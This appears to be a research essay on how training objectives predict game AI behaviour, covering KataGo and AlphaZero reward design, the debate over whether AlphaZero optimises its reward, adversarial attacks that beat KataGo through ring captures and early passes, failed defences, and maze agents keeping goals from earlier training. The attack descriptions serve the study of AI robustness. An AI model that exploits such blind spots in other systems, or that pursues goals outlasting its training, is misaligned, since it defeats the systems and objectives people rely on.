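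## Where knowing the objective predicts play, and where it fails

In Go, playing to win and playing to win by as many points as possible lead to different moves mainly once one side is clearly ahead.

### Winning, and winning by more

AlphaGo's objective depends only on who wins, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trace the poor endgame moves of AlphaGo and its successors to this objective. When such a program is ahead, it loses nothing by giving up points, and it gains if doing so leads to a simpler position that is slightly safer. When it is behind, losing by five points is no better than losing by thirty, so it should gamble on any line with a small chance of winning.

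KataGo has a different objective. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper by its creator David Wu, adds a term for points so that the program is more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The search maximises the average of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.4 for most of the training run. On a full-sized board, one extra point near the predicted margin adds about 0.013, equivalent to raising the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points. The arctangent flattens out, so large and unlikely gains add little.

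Suppose a program that expects to win by five points has three moves to choose from. With invented figures, the three objectives score them as follows:

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin, won or lost | Win or loss only | KataGo's objective | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Ambitious | 97% | 11 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 10.3 |
| Reckless | 80% | 11 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 6.6 |

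AlphaGo's objective favours the safe move, while KataGo's objective and maximising points alone both favour the ambitious one. If the ambitious move is not available, KataGo's objective also favours the safe move, but a program that maximises points alone plays the reckless one.

KataGo's objective also makes it gamble less when behind. Suppose quiet play is certain to lose by five points, while an invasion wins by five if it works and loses by 25 if it fails. A program that counts only wins should invade no matter how small the chance of success. With KataGo's objective, it should invade only if that chance exceeds about 9%.

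Pasqualini and colleagues trained a program on points alone, using a small 9 by 9 board. It played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, and won only one. In several balanced positions it tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. We would expect this from a program trained on points, but it was also weaker than a comparable one trained on wins and losses, so some of the overreaching may be misjudgement.

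In chess, the corresponding difference is between winning and winning quickly. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, a user of Leela Chess Zero reported that in won positions it gave away pieces for nothing and finished the game only when a draw under the 50-move rule was close. The rule allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In another TalkChess thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a user replied by pointing out that a win in 100 moves earns Leela the same single point as a faster one.

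Leela's developers changed this behaviour by adding a network output that estimates how long the game will last, so that the search could take shorter routes to a win (release note for Leela's engine, Lc0, 2020). According to Haque (2021), the output predicts the number of turns remaining.

### Whether AlphaZero optimises its reward

These examples suggest that AlphaZero-style programs pursue the exact quantity their designers wrote down. The writer Gwern Branwen and the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner disagree about whether they do.

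Branwen argues that it is. With enough simulations, a tree search reaches the end of every line, where the rules determine the true result, and any errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view, the network is only a cache that stores the results of earlier searches so that the program doesn't have to repeat them. Mistakes in the cache don't change what the program computes, and training eventually corrects them. Branwen cites Go programs' slack endgames and their gambles when behind as evidence.

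Turner replies that AlphaZero's search rarely uses the reward directly. Most simulations stop in the middle of a game, where a learned evaluator estimates the position's value. The evaluator learned from past rewards, but it may have learned to track something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would accept Branwen's description if AlphaZero relied mostly on searching over direct rewards, but thinks it does not.

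The slack endgames don't settle the dispute, because an evaluator trained to predict wins and losses would also ignore the margin of victory, even if the search never reached the end of a game. Branwen's point about unlimited search is correct, but no program can search chess or Go to the end from the opening. Turner's point is about what could happen, and doesn't show that AlphaZero's evaluator has learned the wrong thing.

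The moves favoured by the reward and by the evaluator are mostly the same in ordinary games, so a test of the two accounts has to use cases where those moves differ.

### If losing counted as winning

Suppose a programmer reverses a trained AlphaZero's scoring, but only at play time. The search scores checkmate as −1 for the side that delivers it and +1 for the other side. Both players use the new scoring, so their aims remain opposed. The network keeps the policy and value outputs it learned under the old scoring.

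In the opening, the program develops its pieces, attacks and wins material almost exactly as before. A search of 800 simulations reaches hardly any finished games, so nearly every value in the tree comes from the old evaluator.

The change appears when checkmate is within reach. Suppose the program can either give mate in one move, which has a prior of 90%, or play a quiet move that keeps a crushing position, which has a prior of 10%. The old evaluator rates the quiet move at 0.95. With an exploration constant of 1.5, the search tries the mate first because of its prior, gets a score of −1 for it, and turns to the quiet move. By the end of the search, the mate has about 19 of the 800 visits, and the program plays the quiet move.

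The program would probably go on like this for some time. The evaluator still rates the program's winning position close to +1, so the program has no reason to give its pieces away. As the 50-move limit approaches, the search finds draws, which score 0 compared with 0.95 for playing on, so the program moves a pawn or captures something to restart the count. It would therefore play to win but avoid ending the game, whereas someone who knew only the new objective would expect it to play for a loss from the first move.

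The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui would behave differently, because half of each evaluation came from a playout to the end of the game, scored by the rules. If the value network gives a position 0.4 and the playouts also average 0.4, reversing the scoring changes the playout average to −0.4 and the combined value to zero. When all moves have values near zero, the search divides its visits in proportion to the priors. The program would then mostly play the moves its human-trained policy gave the highest probability.

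A policy-only agent never consults the score. It would give checkmate with the same 90% probability as before.

| Player under reversed scoring | Far from the end of the game | When the end is in reach |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, with search | Plays to win, as before | Avoids winning |
| AlphaGo, with search and playouts | Mostly follows its human-trained policy | Avoids winning |
| Policy-only agent | Plays to win, as before | Wins |
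| AlphaZero, retrained under the new scoring | Plays to lose | Avoids winning |

The last row describes what training should eventually produce. The value output would first learn the new scores for positions near the end of the game, and later searches would extend them to earlier and earlier positions, towards the opening.

The programmer could instead reverse the value output along with the final scores. AlphaZero would then avoid good positions from the start, but its estimates would still be unreliable. The old output predicts who wins when both sides try to win, and reversing its sign doesn't make it predict who loses when both try to lose.

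Branwen's account therefore fits the whole system, including future training, and the part of a game that the search can follow to the end. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, that part is the entire game. Turner's account fits a trained chess or Go program during most of a game, when it chooses moves that lead to positions its evaluator rates highly. Which account fits depends on whether the observer counts training as part of the system, as does the result of the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents.

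### A ring of stones

If the evaluator is badly wrong about some kind of position, an opponent can exploit the error without playing well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to do this against KataGo. The attacker learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it predicted the reply using KataGo's own policy instead of assuming KataGo would play the best move.

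The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. One proposed explanation for why the network treats some ring-shaped groups as safe when they aren't is that it counts eyes by passing information from stone to neighbouring stone. Around a ring, it could count the same eye more than once.

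Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Extra search reduced the attacker's success slowly:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The first budget already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and the last takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the fall from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

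The attacker loses to amateur Go players. A forecaster who knew only that KataGo plays to win and has superhuman strength might give it a 99.9% chance of beating such an opponent. Over games like the 1,000 in the table, that forecast has an average log score of −6.7. A forecaster who had seen earlier games and gave the attacker a 97% chance would average −0.12, but no such games existed before the experiment.

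People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

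Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

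| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unwanted gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
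| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives the attacker two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids.

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. But each defender learned less than a human would from the same examples. To people, the different rings are minor variations, all about equally easy to handle, but the retrained networks often failed when the ring's size or the stones inside it changed.

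The vision transformer result is evidence that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. If that opponent doesn't know how to attack a ring, the program doesn't learn to defend one.

According to the Go teacher Nate Morse, by August 2026 the ring attack no longer worked for people who tried it against KataGo. In an interview with Frank Lantz, Morse also said he expected that many other weaknesses remain and that most are harder for people to understand. Earlier versions of KataGo had also become safe against known attacks, but then lost to attackers trained specifically against those versions.

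### Values in positions that the program avoids

Nobody can list every position that a network misjudges in a game as large as Go. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) uses games small enough to solve exactly. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played perfectly, then compared its value output with the true result in every legal position.

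Many of the values were wrong, and some predicted a near-certain loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. A perfect player avoids most legal positions, so it can have wrong values for them and still never lose.

The policy and value outputs also contradicted each other in some positions, where the policy chose the winning move but the value output predicted a loss. This can happen because AlphaZero's training formula penalises errors in the two outputs separately and has no term that makes them agree. Search then corrects the moves, which hides the problem.

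Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement between the program's values and its move probabilities by converting the value after each legal move into a probability proportional to e raised to that value, then comparing the two sets of probabilities. This method overstates the disagreement. Suppose one of five legal moves wins, the others lose, and the value output is exactly right. The formula gives the winning move only 65%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% counts as partly misaligned. The direct comparison with the true results avoids this flaw, so it is stronger evidence.

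To reduce the errors, the researchers made AlphaZero choose some training moves using only its value output. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value differed most from the original's. The two changes together cut the average value error by up to 55% across tic-tac-toe, a 4 by 4 version and Connect Four.

Variety alone may not be enough in a larger game. KataGo's original training already included unusual positions. In 5% of games, for example, the program picked the best of a few random moves early on and then continued normally. A ring attack takes many consistent moves to set up, so small random changes would rarely produce one.

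When KataGo does not defend its threatened ring, it still chooses moves that its own value estimates favour. A forecaster would need those estimates, not the true values, to predict its moves, as with AlphaGo's reply to Lee Sedol's wedge.

### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which Morse puts at about 18 points. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap and the fact that Pelrine had already beaten KataGo repeatedly with the ring attack, which Shin did not use.

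The result was still surprising. Morse says FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. At that rate, a professional would have about a 3% chance of winning at least two games out of three. But Shin is much stronger than most professionals, and the organisers had turned off both KataGo's special handicap mode and its search during the opponent's turn.

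In handicap mode, KataGo uses what it learned from games between a copy with more search and a copy with less, so it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may answer wrongly. Handicap mode was off in the first game, but KataGo's second stone was an unusual approach to a corner that looked like this kind of play. Shin inferred that the program was trying to exploit him, a goal its settings did not give it. He played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. Morse considers the move extremely unlikely with those settings and has no explanation for it.

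In the second game, the players followed a long, complicated corner sequence that Shin had memorised from KataGo's own earlier answers. Morse thinks the program misjudged the sequence because it predicted that a human would make mistakes in the complications and had no information about Shin's preparation.

This explanation fits poorly with the settings. Without handicap mode, KataGo's search uses its own policy and values to predict the opponent's replies, so it would model Shin as answering about as well as KataGo, whether from memory or calculation. KataGo may have rated the sequence as no worse than its alternatives in a game it was already losing. Morse's broader point is sound, because a program that predicts opponents from its own play can't account for what a particular human has studied.

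Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave back only about seven points of his advantage. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up some of them to simplify the position. Knowing that Shin wanted to win, and did not care by how much, would have helped a forecaster, as with AlphaGo's endgames.

### Goals that outlast their training

Board-game programs usually train on a single objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents whose objective changed, and tested what the agents pursued when neither objective specified what to do.

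The agents moved through small mazes, using a network to choose their actions, without search. In each training stage, an agent earned a reward for reaching an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second stage with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

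The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, even though training had not rewarded any particular choice between them. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, much like an Elo rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in held-out pairs. The predictions were correct for about 90% of these pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept pursuing features from the first stage after the second stage stopped rewarding them. When both goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened what it learned about the new feature.

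Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training stage raises the values of the rewarded object's features until they add up to a fixed target, and features that are easier to learn receive a larger share.

For example, suppose shape takes four times as large a share as colour, the target is 1, and all values start at zero. An agent trains on a red cross and then on either a black ring or a red ring:

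| Feature | After the red cross | Then a black ring | Then a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

After the black ring, the model assigns equal value to a blue cross and a blue ring, even though the latest stage rewarded only a ring. After the red ring, the ring gains less value because the shared colour supplies part of the target. The agent would then prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, the opposite of what its latest objective suggests. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another.

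The researchers fitted 57 shared settings to data that included results from additional agents trained with distracting objects. When they fitted the settings only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. The model did better than the simpler alternatives in every test.

The experiments used simple mazes, one type of network, one training method and one run for each training history, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other systems. The comparison between models is more informative for forecasting. A version that used only the last objective predicted the agents' choices less well than the full model. A version that used both objectives but ignored their order predicted them almost as well as the full model, although order clearly mattered for some agents.
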